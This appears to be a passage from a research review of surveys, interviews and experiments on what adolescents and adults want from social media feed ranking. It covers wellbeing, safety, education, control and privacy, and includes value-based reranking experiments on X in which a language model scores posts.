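In *The Psychology of Virality*, a review of existing research rather than a replication of the survey, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) argue that widely shared content is often not widely liked. If so, a share is weak evidence of preference, and a platform that weights shares heavily may promote posts that many users would rather not see.

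A much larger survey suggests that people in different countries expect similar things of platforms. In *A cross-country examination of normative expectations of social media platforms*, Stroud, Wilner and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from over 20,000 people in 20 countries about 14 things platforms might do, such as showing reliable information and making sure people feel safe. Respondents' country and the platform they used most made only small differences to what they considered important.

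The data are probably at least five years old, however. New_ Public's *New Report! Digital Platform Experiences During the Pandemic* (2021) describes a survey with a matching design, covering 20,000 people in 20 countries, which an organisation co-directed by Stroud released in January 2021. In follow-up research, New_ Public found that expectations had changed little during the pandemic. It also asked how well Facebook, Facebook Messenger, Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube were doing. No service had a majority of users who said it performed well on any of the 14 qualities.

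A Reuters Institute survey in eight countries found that people also value contact with friends and family and easy access to information, but worry about misinformation, bias and privacy. Feeds may not serve the wish for contact well. *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, reports that people see twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family.

### Young people in the UK

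While the UK government was considering a ban on social media for under-16s, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the research company Savanta to survey 9,017 people aged 10 to 21 and 5,010 parents. DSIT published the findings in July 2026. Savanta recruited these respondents from its panels to represent the country. Savanta also put the same questions on a government website as a public consultation open to anyone, which more than 5,000 young people and 39,116 parents answered.

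DSIT's *Children's Wellbeing Online* relies mainly on the panel because people with strong views are more likely to answer an open consultation. The two groups' answers can differ widely. Among parents of 10- to 15-year-olds, 42 per cent of the panel agreed that the benefits of social media outweighed the risks for their child, compared with 11 per cent of consultation respondents.

The question most relevant to ranking was about which features make children want to keep using social media. Respondents in the young people's panel picked endless scrolling (42 per cent), likes or comments on posts (41 per cent), recommended content (36 per cent), conversation streaks (35 per cent), autoplay (32 per cent) and notifications (30 per cent).

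Savanta asked what keeps children on the apps, so the 42 per cent figure for endless scrolling doesn't show how many want it removed. A respondent might also pick recommended content because she enjoys it. None of the panel findings on social media shows how many young people would prefer a less personalised feed or more control over the one they have. Algorithms and endless scrolling were the biggest topic at the youth workshops that accompanied the survey, but the workshops can't show how common the participants' views are.

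Parents seem more concerned about the algorithm than young people. When Savanta asked parents to rank the three most persuasive features, 63 per cent included content recommendation algorithms, compared with 36 per cent of young people who selected them. These figures aren't directly comparable, because parents had to choose three features while young people could choose as many as they liked. But recommendations still ranked first among parents and third among young people.

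Young people gave a clearer answer on time limits. Savanta described "some ways that apps and websites could be limited for children" and asked whether respondents would support them.

| Sample | Daily limit for each app | Overnight limit | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, aged 10–12 | 59% | 59% | 82% |
| Panel, aged 13–15 | 58% | 54% | 80% |
| Panel, aged 16–21 | 65% | 64% | 87% |
| Public consultation, aged 10–21 | 48% | 54% | 64% |

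The oldest group supports the limits most, which DSIT thinks is likely to reflect experience of managing late-night use. Another reason may be that many of them are adults, so a limit for children would not affect them. The answers from 13- to 15-year-olds are more informative because the limits would apply to them, and a majority still supported each one. A feed that stopped after an hour would reduce viewing time, so what many young people say they want here conflicts directly with engagement goals.

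In the young people's panel, 76 per cent agreed that limiting certain features for under-16s would make social media safer, as did 62 per cent of young people in the consultation. They were thinking mostly about contact and privacy. When asked what to block for under-16s, 76 per cent of the panel chose connecting with or talking to strangers, and 69 per cent chose location sharing. Changing the order of posts would do little about either. Harmful content comes up mainly in a question about what a ban would achieve, where 37 per cent of those aged 16 to 21 and 30 per cent of those aged 10 to 12 expected children to see less inappropriate content. A platform could not work out from these answers how far to demote harmful posts such as extreme diet videos.

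Savanta also found that 82 per cent of young people say social media helps them feel connected to others, while 39 per cent say it sometimes makes them anxious. Anxiety was more common among girls and young women (45 per cent) than among boys and young men (34 per cent), and 48 per cent of disabled respondents reported it. A value weight for wellbeing might therefore matter much more to some users than to others.

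Among 16- to 21-year-olds, 36 per cent saw more negatives than positives in social media for children, compared with 15 per cent of younger respondents. In the American polls, under-30s like algorithmic feeds more than any other age group. If British 16- to 21-year-olds do too, many of them like how the feed picks posts but doubt that social media is good for children.

Support for a ban also rises with age. In the panel, 17 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds supported a full ban for under-16s, compared with 40 per cent of those aged 16 to 21. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are less likely than older Americans to support social media* (2026) found that, among American adults, the youngest were the least willing to support policies aimed at minors. People seem more willing to support restrictions the further they are from the age at which they would have to follow them.

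### Educational posts and lessons about feeds

A teenager who asks for more education may want physics explainers in her feed, or she may want someone to teach her how the feed works. Ranking can only help with the first.

Rathje and colleagues found that people think educational posts should go viral. DSIT's summary for young people (2026) also lists educational and revision content among what young people want to keep. *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026), by Sprout Social, reports what makes people stop scrolling to look at a post. Entertainment or humour was named by 30 per cent, educational value or usefulness by 26 per cent, the post's look by 20 per cent, the creator's personality by 17 per cent and the sound by 5 per cent. Sprout Social sells social media software, and people are not always good judges of what catches their eye. Still, education came close to entertainment, and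 each respondent seems to have given only one main answer.

The research organisation foundry10 and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,027 US high school students aged 14 to 18, and foundry10 described the results in an article for BOLD. Only 19 per cent had been taught anything about how algorithms work as part of their social media education, and 14 per cent had ever taken a course in digital or social media literacy. Students named algorithms among the subjects they most wanted to learn about, along with privacy settings and healthy habits. Most (63 per cent) thought conversations about social media should start before age 13.

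When foundry10 asked students which factors influence what appears in their feeds, the students identified fewer than half on average. This is a reason for caution about any poll that asks teenagers whether they like algorithms, because a student who doesn't know what determines her feed may answer based on how she felt about the last few videos she saw.

Adults also seem to want control over their feeds. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a study by the consultancy MTM in which 94 per cent of regular users had taken some action to manage what their feeds showed them. This figure doesn't measure how much effort people would put into managing their feeds or whether their actions worked.

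### Agreement, and what happens when people have to choose

Some wishes are common in almost every group, while others depend on age, heavy use or the wording of the question.

| Wish | How widely people share it | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts | Widely, with little difference by politics | Asking whether companies should stop false posts divides Democrats and Republicans |
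| Safety | By large majorities of parents and young people in the UK | Support is lower among young people who answered the open consultation |
| Educational posts | Widely | Entertainment comes slightly ahead when people give one main answer |
| Time limits for children | By majorities in every age group of the UK panel | Those aged 16 to 21 are keener than those aged 13 to 15 |
| Algorithmic order | By about a quarter of US adults | Under-30s and the heaviest users prefer it, and "personalized recommendations" is more popular than "algorithm-based" |

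Most of these answers required no trade-off. In Rathje and colleagues' survey, for example, respondents could say that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should all go viral without saying which posts should be shown less.

In Savanta's survey of parents, 76 per cent agreed that social media should have a minimum age of at least 16. When the same parents had to rank that kind of ban against other measures, only 16 per cent put it first, while 44 per cent chose a minimum age for the riskiest functions and 31 per cent chose limits on time. A parent can support a ban and still prefer another measure, so the level of support for a ban did not show which measure parents most wanted.

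Few surveys ask users how much of one kind of content they would give up for another. A finding that 76 per cent of people want something shows only how common the wish is. A survey could instead show a student pairs of feeds and ask which she would rather have. The first feed might have three comedy clips and one physics explainer, and the second two of each. If she picks the second, she values the extra explainer more than the comedy clip it replaces. Repeating this with accurate news, friends' posts and diet videos would show how much of one she would give up for another, which a designer needs to know to set a value weight.

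## Interviews and workshops with adolescents

Adolescents who talk about their feeds at length often describe wanting things that conflict. A 16-year-old girl in Ireland told researchers that she enjoyed personalised content, although "sometimes it's too good and I end up scrolling for ages". A few dozen conversations can show what adolescents mean by words such as safety and control, and what they might have to give up to get them, but not how many people feel as this girl does.

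### Who took part and what researchers asked

The girl was one of 87 students aged 15 to 18 from five Irish schools. Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *A Seat at The Table*, held a focus group of about two hours with each school. Students sat with friends at small tables, wrote their thoughts on sticky notes and discussed six scenarios. In the first five, a person loses up to an hour to an app, gets a useful study tip, sees posts that don't match who they are, watches an upsetting video and is then shown more, or comes across content they disagree with. In the last, students were asked to design a new feature.

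Four of the six scenarios describe something going wrong, and each session opened with a talk about how recommendation works. Some of the students' emphasis on harm, and some of their fluency about algorithms, may therefore come from the session. In *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions*, Rides, Pote and Watling (2024) began more neutrally, asking 34 pupils aged 11 to 15 for the best and worst things about social media. At the end, they asked the pupils what they would change, and many wanted to keep everything the same. However, those pupils were younger, all went to one UK school, and had spent most of the session on likes and comments.

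In the Irish study, teachers picked the classes and the researchers excused students whom the topic might distress, so the sample is probably missing some of those with the worst experiences. Students also sat with friends, who may have echoed one another. Nyhan and colleagues accepted that risk because students in assigned groups visibly worried about being judged.

Two 2026 papers by Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues report the same set of interviews with 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* develops a theory of how feeds affect wellbeing, and *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* examines seven kinds of content. Before an hour-long interview, each participant sent between two and ten screenshots from TikTok's For You page or Instagram's Explore page. The screenshots tied the conversation to real posts,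 but participants chose them and could leave out anything embarrassing. Nineteen participants were female, and some were recruited through mental health networks. Their average age was 17, so they described being 12 or 13 from memory.

A Delft University of Technology study, *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms* (Figueroa, Marin and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for its method than as evidence of what teenagers want. The researchers call their focus group adolescent, but its six members were 18 to 25, with an average age of 24. The group discussed one app, Dime, which is marketed as good for wellbeing. The researchers also interviewed six experts, then broke wellbeing down into narrower values, turned each value into norms (concrete statements of what should happen), and turned the norms into design requirements. For example, authenticity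 led to the norm that people should share sincere posts, which led to the requirement to remove visible like counts or beauty filters.

Young people had a larger part in shaping three other projects:

- Sumter, Nassen and colleagues, in *Scrollternatives*, describe a four-day design sprint in early 2026 at a college in Utrecht. Fourteen students came to the first session and eight to each of the others. They built clickable prototypes and tested them on their peers.
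- The American Academy of Pediatrics wrote a design guide with its teen advisors and last updated it in May 2026. The text says "we" throughout and records no disagreements, so it is hard to tell which requests came from the teenagers.
- In the UK, young people helped design and lead the seven workshops that accompanied DSIT's survey, which drew more than 200 participants aged 10 to 18.

### Training the algorithm

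Many adolescents know that the feed responds to what they do, and they try to influence it. One Irish 16-year-old likes videos so that the app will show her more of the same when she is in the mood. A 13-year-old told Rides and colleagues that liking enough good posts keeps the bad ones away. An Irish boy who came across an upsetting video on Instagram scrolled quickly past the similar ones that followed, "and it just went away".

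A ranking system can recommend more of what people dislike because it records what they did but not why. An 18-year-old in the UK study complained, "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it." Irish students who opened the comments to see whether others disagreed too found that the app then recommended more of the same content. X, for example, gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, and objections count as replies.

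Likes can also be a poor guide to what adolescents enjoy. One 12-year-old told Rides and colleagues about pressing like on videos they didn't enjoy, to support the creator. A 13-year-old described people complimenting friends' photos "out of fear", and a 14-year-old would add a laughing emoji to an unfunny post to spare a friend's feelings. Some of adolescents' apparent preferences are therefore politeness, which a platform that boosts posts from mutual friends could easily treat as a sign of taste.

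Opinions differ on how well the training works. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that students' efforts rarely changed their feeds for long, and the UK interviewees described the process as slow and inconsistent. At the DSIT workshops, some younger children said they kept seeing things after indicating that they weren't interested, while older teenagers said they had learned to manage their feeds better. None of these studies compared a feed before and after someone tried to change it. Students may underestimate their effect on the feed because they notice when an unwanted video comes back but can't see the videos that the algorithm dropped.

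### What each value would change in the ranking

The table lists requests from all these studies. Most of the ranking changes in the third column are inferences from the requests, since adolescents usually described the feed they wanted rather than how to produce it.

| Value | What adolescents asked for | What a ranking algorithm would do differently | What this strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Positive experiences ahead of viewing time, and less repetition of upsetting themes | Lower the score of each further post on a distressing theme, and let old signals fade | Staying informed, finding support, engagement |
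| Personalisation | A feed that fits their interests without holding them there | Keep predicting interests, but give less weight to predicted viewing time | Engagement, and autonomy if the fit becomes too close |
| Safety | Posts suited to their age, and filters for nudity, violence and hate | Remove or sharply demote such posts, with stricter rules for younger users | Privacy, and communities that filters misjudge |
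| Education | Tutorials, revision help and reliable health information | Add a positive weight for useful and accurate posts | Entertainment and relief from stress |
| Control | Quick feedback that works, topic menus and firm time limits | Let explicit choices outweigh inferred interests, and stop adding posts at the limit | Ease of use, and freedom to change one's mind |
| Privacy | Less profiling, no identity documents and no contact from unknown adults | Use fewer personal inputs, and keep teenagers' accounts out of strangers' feeds | Personalisation and safety |

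### Wellbeing and repeated posts

In the UK study, repeated exposure to similar posts harmed or helped the young people more than single posts did. A 17-year-old said that one video about war was less likely to overwhelm her than "quite a lot of them". An 18-year-old enjoyed a gentle trend about self-harm scars, but as she kept interacting with it, the posts became graphic and she pressed "not interested". But for some participants, regularly seeing posts from people like themselves built a sense of belonging.

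Winstone and colleagues found both benefits and risks in all seven kinds of content: entertainment, consumerism, identity, mental health, news and activism, body image, and AI-generated posts. A platform therefore could not serve wellbeing simply by demoting one kind. It would need to track how much of each kind a user had already seen, which a formula that scores each post separately does not do.

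Suppose a platform halves a diet video's score for each one the student has already seen that week. In the earlier example, the diet video scored 0.57 and came third of five. If she has already seen one, the next scores 0.285, below the friend's news at 0.47 and the physics explainer at 0.30. After two, the score is about 0.14. The student can still come across a diet video, but diet videos need much higher predicted engagement to fill her feed. A University of Bristol policy briefing based on the UK interviews, *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, recommends limits on repeated distressing content, more varied recommendations and a simple way to reset the feed.

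Such a limit works only if the platform recognises the theme. Participants saw idealised bodies in posts about travel, fitness and food, as well as in posts about appearance. One 19-year-old believed holiday posts were shaping her idea of how she should look on holiday, even when she wasn't paying attention to the women in them. A rule that counted only videos labelled as dieting would miss these posts. A broad limit on distressing news would cause a different problem, because the 17-year-old who found the war videos overwhelming also thought it was better to know about such things.

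Some participants also said that posts about self-harm or eating disorders kept appearing after they had recovered. Discounting old signals faster would help them, but the algorithm would also discount signals of harmless interests. One participant found self-harm content validating at 13 but later came to see it as harmful. If surveyed at 13, they might have rated those posts positively, so young users' answers about what helps them are not always a safe basis for ranking.

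Winstone and colleagues did not measure how often posts recurred or how participants' moods changed. Someone who feels low may notice sad posts more, even if the feed contains no more of them than before. The participants' accounts are consistent with how engagement ranking works, but they can't show how much of the repetition the algorithm caused.

Adolescents' idea of healthy use covers much more than the order of posts. For the UK participants, it included spending time offline and talking to friends directly instead of scrolling. Students in Utrecht judged a session by whether it had felt worthwhile, and didn't necessarily regret a long one spent on something inspiring or educational. It would therefore be wrong for a platform to treat every extra minute as either a harm or a benefit to them.

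### Personalisation that works too well

Few adolescents in these studies wanted to get rid of personalisation. One Irish boy called the algorithm "Perfect as it is", and others said it made content more interesting and relevant. The Utrecht students wanted an algorithm that worked for them instead of constantly pulling at their attention, but they did not see the algorithm itself as the problem.

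The same accuracy also makes a feed harder to leave. An Irish 16-year-old said she got distracted because nearly every video matched her interests. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, better matching can raise both the value of each item and the chance that it keeps the user scrolling on impulse. Adolescents can therefore praise personalisation and regret their scrolling without contradicting themselves.

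Figueroa and colleagues describe a related tension between personalisation and autonomy. Participants in their focus group felt that feeds influenced them in ways they didn't always notice. One said that some ideas would never have occurred to them without Instagram. The researchers propose letting users adjust the level of algorithmic recommendation so that they can make informed choices about it.

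The effect of that setting depends on what replaces the personal predictions. If the platform ranks by general popularity, the student sees what most people like instead of what she likes, which hardly makes her more autonomous. If it shows posts from accounts she follows, she sees people she has chosen but misses the stranger who explains physics well. The platform could also keep the personal predictions but base them on topics she has picked. Nyhan and colleagues suggest topic categories to help users browse with a purpose and rely less on the engagement-based feed.

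A platform could also end the feed after a set time without changing how it ranks posts. Students in Utrecht imagined setting a time limit each time they opened the app. When the time ran out, they would see no new posts but could still chat. The feed would still match their interests and they could stay in touch with friends, but the company would lose the extra viewing time that an endless feed brings.

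### Safety

When the Irish students complained about safety, they often described how one recommendation led to another. Girls at one table said that TikTok's recommendations had gone from dress inspiration to pornography. Others described ordinary posts followed by violence, hate or self-harm material that they had rarely looked for. Several wanted filters to block or blur chosen types of content, and versions of the apps that showed only age-appropriate material.

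A platform can remove a post from a young user's inventory, which guarantees that it won't appear, or give it a large negative weight in ranking, which makes it unlikely to appear. Removal suits content that nobody wants a 13-year-old to see. The American Academy of Pediatrics guide allows either approach for content flagged for hate speech, discrimination, dangerous challenges or harmful behaviour. It also recommends that platforms stop engagement from amplifying provocative or controversial posts.

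The experience of an 18-year-old in the UK study shows why crude filters could do harm. He had been the only trans student in a school of a thousand, and valued seeing online that there were others. But homophobic videos carried the same hashtags as supportive ones, and he felt that TikTok sometimes couldn't tell them apart. A filter on those hashtags would remove both, and one that relied on users' reports could be worse, since hostile users can report the supportive videos. To protect him, the platform would have to assess the content of each video.

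Adolescents may describe a pattern accurately but be wrong about its cause. Irish students said that content got worse late at night, and one said the change came at ten o'clock. The algorithm might recommend different posts at that hour, but tired users might also linger on different posts or find the same ones more upsetting. A platform could set stricter limits at night either way, but only a record of its recommendations would show whether the posts had changed.

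Adolescents also described contact from strangers, which ranking does little to prevent. Irish girls reported that older men had messaged them and offered money for explicit material. At one DSIT workshop, a facilitator asked participants to stand if a stranger had ever contacted them online, and everyone did.

### Education and accuracy

Adolescents mostly described educational content as something they already valued in their feeds. Those at the DSIT workshops followed study accounts and watched revision livestreams, and the Utrecht students learned from tutorials. The main requests in the Irish study did not include more educational posts, even though one of its scenarios featured a study tip. The clearest request for a ranking change, in the American Academy of Pediatrics guide, is for platforms to highlight uplifting, educational and creative content over sensational trends.

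Giving educational content more weight in the ranking would sometimes conflict with users' need for relief. A 19-year-old in the UK study opened TikTok when she was bored or not feeling well, hoping for cute videos. A 17-year-old used social media as a distraction during a bereavement. More educational videos would not have helped either of them at those moments. The platform could adjust the weight to what the user has come for, but it would then have to ask or guess.

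For health questions, the guide's recommendations cover search as well as the feed. If a teenager searches for "depression" or a term linked to eating disorders, the guide recommends that the platform show material that health professionals have approved instead of other users' posts. This prioritises accuracy where mistakes could do most harm. But some of the UK participants valued hearing from others with similar experiences, which approved material can't provide.

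Concerns about accuracy often involved AI-generated content. A mandatory label on such content was the most consistent practical demand at the DSIT workshops. Many UK interviewees tried not to interact with AI-generated posts, which they often found confusing or unsettling, but the posts kept appearing. The American guide goes further than labels and recommends that platforms demote AI-generated filler or let teenagers turn off content that may be AI-generated. Unlike a label, either of these options would change the order of posts.

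### Control and time limits

Most of the Irish students understood control as a small action with a visible result. They wanted a report button with fewer steps, a "not interested" button that made a difference, and a menu for editing their interests. One suggested a quick survey asking whether users wanted to change their For You page. Some wanted to opt out of AI-based recommendations entirely.

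A platform could meet the first of these wishes by giving explicit choices more weight in ranking than passive viewing. If the student asks for fewer diet videos and then watches one to the end, the platform would still show her fewer, at least until she changed the setting. However, a careless tap could hide something she likes for weeks, so she would need an easy way to see and undo her choices. The University of Bristol's briefing also calls for platforms to test such controls with children, to show that the controls work and that children can understand them.

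One Irish boy thought that an option to filter personal feeds, which students had proposed, would make the platform "more addictive" and suit the developers perfectly. A better filter removes the boring and upsetting posts that might have made a person stop scrolling. Giving users more control over what they see can therefore reduce their control over how long they spend on the platform, unless they also have some way to end the session.

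The studies seem to disagree on time limits. An Irish 17-year-old wanted a "non-negotiable" timer that closed the app, and another student dismissed TikTok's time warning as "performative". The young adults in Delft preferred to choose and personalise their reminders, and Figueroa and colleagues warn that a forced pop-up after five minutes of scrolling could just annoy people. The American guide recommends extra friction and reminders by default during school hours, late at night and after 45 minutes of use.

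The Utrecht students had prototypes to try, which makes their answers more informative. They approved of timers in principle, but when asked how they would use one, many said they would take all the time it allowed, extend it, or move to another app. They also disliked fixed intervals and wanted to set the length themselves.

A limit that the student sets in advance and can't easily extend would satisfy most of these wishes, though she could still open another app. The filter for diet videos, which takes a day to switch off, works in a similar way.

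Limits that apply to only one person also put that person at a social disadvantage. In 2022, none of the pupils who spoke to Rides and colleagues wanted to use the option to hide like counts, and one said it would be "hiding your success from yourself". A participant at a DSIT workshop wanted to remove the like feature altogether. These are different people, but one person could hold both views, since a person who hides likes when others don't gives up a status that everyone else keeps. Workshop participants made the same argument about restrictions in general, saying that nobody is left out for following a rule if it applies to everyone on the platform.

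The American guide also recommends simpler and more closely supported platforms for adolescents aged about 11 to 14, and less support from about 15, when teenagers should be developing more self-regulation. This fits the UK interviewees' view that younger adolescents are more vulnerable, though most of them were 16 or older and looking back. Of these studies, only Rides and colleagues and the DSIT workshops included children under 14.

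### Privacy

Adolescents seemed uneasy about how much personal information their feeds used, but not always opposed to it. Some Irish students found the amount of data "a bit weird", while one boy noted matter-of-factly that sharing his location probably brought him local videos. UK participants called it "creepy" how accurately platforms seemed to guess their interests or moods. In Utrecht, privacy came up repeatedly but remained abstract to many students, partly because the settings were hard to find.

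A more private ranking algorithm would use fewer inputs. It might use the topics a student has chosen and the posts she has liked, but not her location or guesses about her mood. Its recommendations would probably fit her less well. It would also be worse at detecting when she is distressed and needs fewer posts on a theme, so privacy conflicts with some measures that would protect her wellbeing.

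The conflict with safety is sharper, because a platform can't show only age-appropriate posts unless it knows the user's age. The Irish students wanted stricter age checks because, as one said, people lie about their age. But one of them objected to having to "send my passport to a company". Some participants at the DSIT workshops were willing to upload a passport or birth certificate, while another warned that hackers could get into the database. If every account had stricter defaults, adolescents wouldn't have to prove their age, but adults would have to prove theirs to lift the restrictions.

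Many of the American guide's privacy requests concern other people's access to teenagers. It asks platforms to make teenagers' accounts private and hide them from algorithms, to prevent location sharing for under-16s, and to block messages from unknown adults. A ranking algorithm could help by leaving posts from those accounts out of strangers' feeds, although young creators would then lose the chance to reach an audience. The guide also asks platforms to tell parents how long a teenager spends on the app and whether the teenager has blocked or flagged anything. A teenager who wanted to keep an upsetting encounter private might then hesitate to use the block or flag button.

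### Doubts that platforms will listen

Many of these adolescents expected little to come of their suggestions. One Irish 16-year-old said, "You're just a number in their system", and another asked what would happen if companies misused their input. Participants at the DSIT workshops knew that the features they disliked made money for the platforms, and wanted binding rules because they didn't trust companies to act voluntarily. The Irish students still wanted a say, and preferred to give their views as a group. One girl said she would take part through school but not through a company.

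This distrust may have shaped many of their requests. A student who has pressed "not interested" many times without result has good reason to want a hard filter or a locked timer instead of another button. These adolescents might ask for milder controls if they had used a feed that followed their instructions.

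## Experiments in which people build or adjust their own feeds

Most adolescents have never used a feed that ranks posts the way they ask. Several research teams have built such feeds, but so far have tested them only on adults, and not on TikTok or Instagram. Their experiments show that a platform could rank posts by values with existing technology. They also show which values people pick when the choice changes what they see. There is much less evidence on whether people would keep using such a feed.

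### Ranking posts by value, step by step

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take the posts that X has already picked for a user and put them in a new order:

1. A language model reads each post, including its images and link descriptions, and scores it from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. A 6 means that the post strongly expresses the value. A 0 means that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it.
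2. The user sets a weight from −1 to 1 for each value. A positive weight asks for more of the value, a negative weight asks for less, and 0 ignores it.
3. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
4. Posts appear in order of their totals, highest first. Posts with equal totals keep the order X gave them.

Like X's own formula, this one is a weighted sum, but it adds up scores that describe the post instead of predictions of what the user will do. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post about security must score four times as high on security as a post about tradition scores on tradition for the two to rank equally.

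A score of 0 can mean either that a post doesn't express a value or that it contradicts it, so an intolerant rant gets the same score for tolerance as a post about the weather. If a user asks for more tolerance, tolerant posts will rise in her feed, but the rant won't fall below the weather post. To push the rant down, she would have to put a negative weight on a value it does express, such as dominance.

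The method also works with other sets of values, so it can rank the student's five posts by wellbeing, education and personal relevance. The scores below are made up. On a school night she gives wellbeing and education a weight of 1 each, and relevance a weight of 0.5. At the weekend she lowers education to 0.5 and raises relevance to 1.

| Post | Place by engagement | Wellbeing | Education | Relevance | School night | Weekend |
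|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Angry political clip | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extreme diet video | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Friend's news | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Physics explainer | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

On a school night the physics explainer moves from last place to first, followed by the friend's news. At the weekend the friend's news comes first. The diet video also overtakes the political clip, because the student has watched diet videos before, which raises its relevance score. Its wellbeing score of 0 doesn't count against it, because a dull but harmless post would also get 0.

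The relevance column needs information that isn't in the posts. A language model that reads only the text can't identify the new driver as the student's friend. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues score content alone, and acknowledge that knowing who wrote a post can change how people interpret the values it expresses. A relevance score would have to come from the accounts and topics the student has chosen, or from the same kind of prediction that engagement ranking already uses.

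### Checking the scores against human raters

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against human ratings of 4,562 posts. At least four people rated each post. The model's score differed from the raters' average by 0.95 points, while a single rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model did worse than a person on only three values (stimulation, hedonism and achievement), and by no more than 0.21 points.

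The comparison slightly favours the model, because its target averages one more rater and so is steadier, but the model still seems about as good as one careful person. An error of nearly a point can matter, because only half a point separates the diet video from the political clip in the student's weekend feed.

A score can also match the average rater but not the user, because people with different backgrounds see different values in the same post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think this may be one reason some participants failed to recognise their own value-ranked feeds. The scores describe only what a post expresses, which can differ from its effect on the reader. A holiday photo may clearly express pleasure and still leave the student feeling worse about her body.

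### Whether people recognise their own values

In March 2025, 141 American adults with X accounts installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You feeds. The participants filled in the 57-item values questionnaire, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues picked each person's four highest-ranked values that appeared in the collected posts. For each value, the researchers ranked up to about 270 posts by that value alone. They showed the participant the top 20 beside X's top 20, without labels, and asked which feed contained more content reflecting the value.

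Participants chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of the 564 trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. If participants guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell the difference, they could tell in about 52 per cent of trials. All four trials were correct for 36.8 per cent of participants, whereas guessing would produce that result for about 6 per cent.

Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People picked the right feed about 90 per cent of the time for caring and for universal concern, but only 62 per cent of the time for self-directed action. For interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others), they did no better than chance, though only 17 trials tested it. One possible reason for the differences is that some values are hard to explain in a sentence. Another is that engagement ranking already favours posts about independence and excitement, so ranking by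 those values changes the feed less.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 adults set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feeds change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues randomly allowed each participant to move one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants then tried to pick out the feed ranked by their own settings, which was again shown beside a feed in X's order and used new posts.

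Those who changed one slider chose correctly in 72.6 per cent of trials, and those who changed more than one in 61.5 per cent. With the same allowance for guessing, the share of trials in which people could really tell falls by about half, from 45 to 23 per cent. Changing even more sliders made no significant difference. The results were similar when the researchers replaced X's order with a random one for people who could move either one slider or all 19, which suggests that participants weren't just recognising posts that X had already shown them.

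Jahanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of thinking about several values at once. The formula may also contribute. A post that scores 3 on each of four chosen values totals 12, twice the total of a post that expresses only one of them, as strongly as possible. The top of the feed could therefore fill with posts that express none of the chosen values strongly.

### How far the new order departs from X's

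Forty-seven of the 250 participants were free to move every slider. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the order of their value-ranked feeds with X's order using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both lists, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical lists, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

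The student's five posts make ten pairs. Her engagement order and her school-night order agree on three of them: comedy above politics, comedy above the diet video, and politics above the diet video. They disagree on the other seven, so tau is (3 − 7) ÷ 10, or −0.4.

For the 47 participants, the average over 188 feeds was 0.06, which means the two orders agreed on about 53 pairs in every 100. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

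A shuffled feed would also score about 0, so the result shows that the two orders are nearly unrelated rather than opposed. All these posts had already passed X's engagement filter. If the pool had included the many posts that X rejected as dull, both rankings might have put some of them near the bottom, and tau might have been higher. Tau also varied widely between individual feeds, from −0.57 to 0.67, and for some people value ranking produced a feed fairly close to the one X already gave them.

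Participants' slider settings also partly matched engagement goals. They raised self-transcendence values, such as caring and tolerance, the most. But they raised openness to change, which includes novelty and pleasure, almost as much, even though pleasure and excitement were already the strongest values in participants' X feeds. They raised self-enhancement and conservation much less.

People's personal values were only a rough guide to what they wanted to see. The average correlation between a person's slider settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39, which means the answers account for about 15 per cent of the variation in the settings. A platform that built users' feeds from their questionnaire answers would often get their wishes wrong.

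These results don't show that people would prefer a value-ranked feed if they used it for months. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked participants to identify the feed that matched certain values, and paid a 50-cent bonus for four correct answers. They didn't ask which feed participants would rather read, and a person could identify the more caring feed but find it dull. Each participant also used the system for only one session, too short for the novelty to wear off or for someone to notice that they now open the app less. Over a longer period, X's predictor might also learn from what people clicked in the new feed and start supplying different posts.

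### Coins, clicks and a feed for someone else

The sliders let people turn up every value at once, whereas in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) made people trade some kinds of post off against others. Young Americans first spent a minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed.

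Half the posts came from reliable, fact-checking or scientific sources, and half from unreliable, conspiracy or fiercely partisan ones. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from the better sources but did not click on them more often.

The researchers counted a person as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post that they had given at most one coin. The interviews were about how people understood this gap, so the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. After others dropped out, 20 people aged 19 to 24 remained. Because of the exclusions, the interviews can't show how common the gap is, and they leave out people whose engagement matched their stated preferences.

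The recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks had a gap, but the definition of a gap is easy to meet. With ten coins to divide among eight posts, someone who spread them evenly would give most kinds of post a single coin, and one click on a conspiracy post would then count as a gap. The two tasks also used different posts, so a click may reflect an unusually tempting headline.

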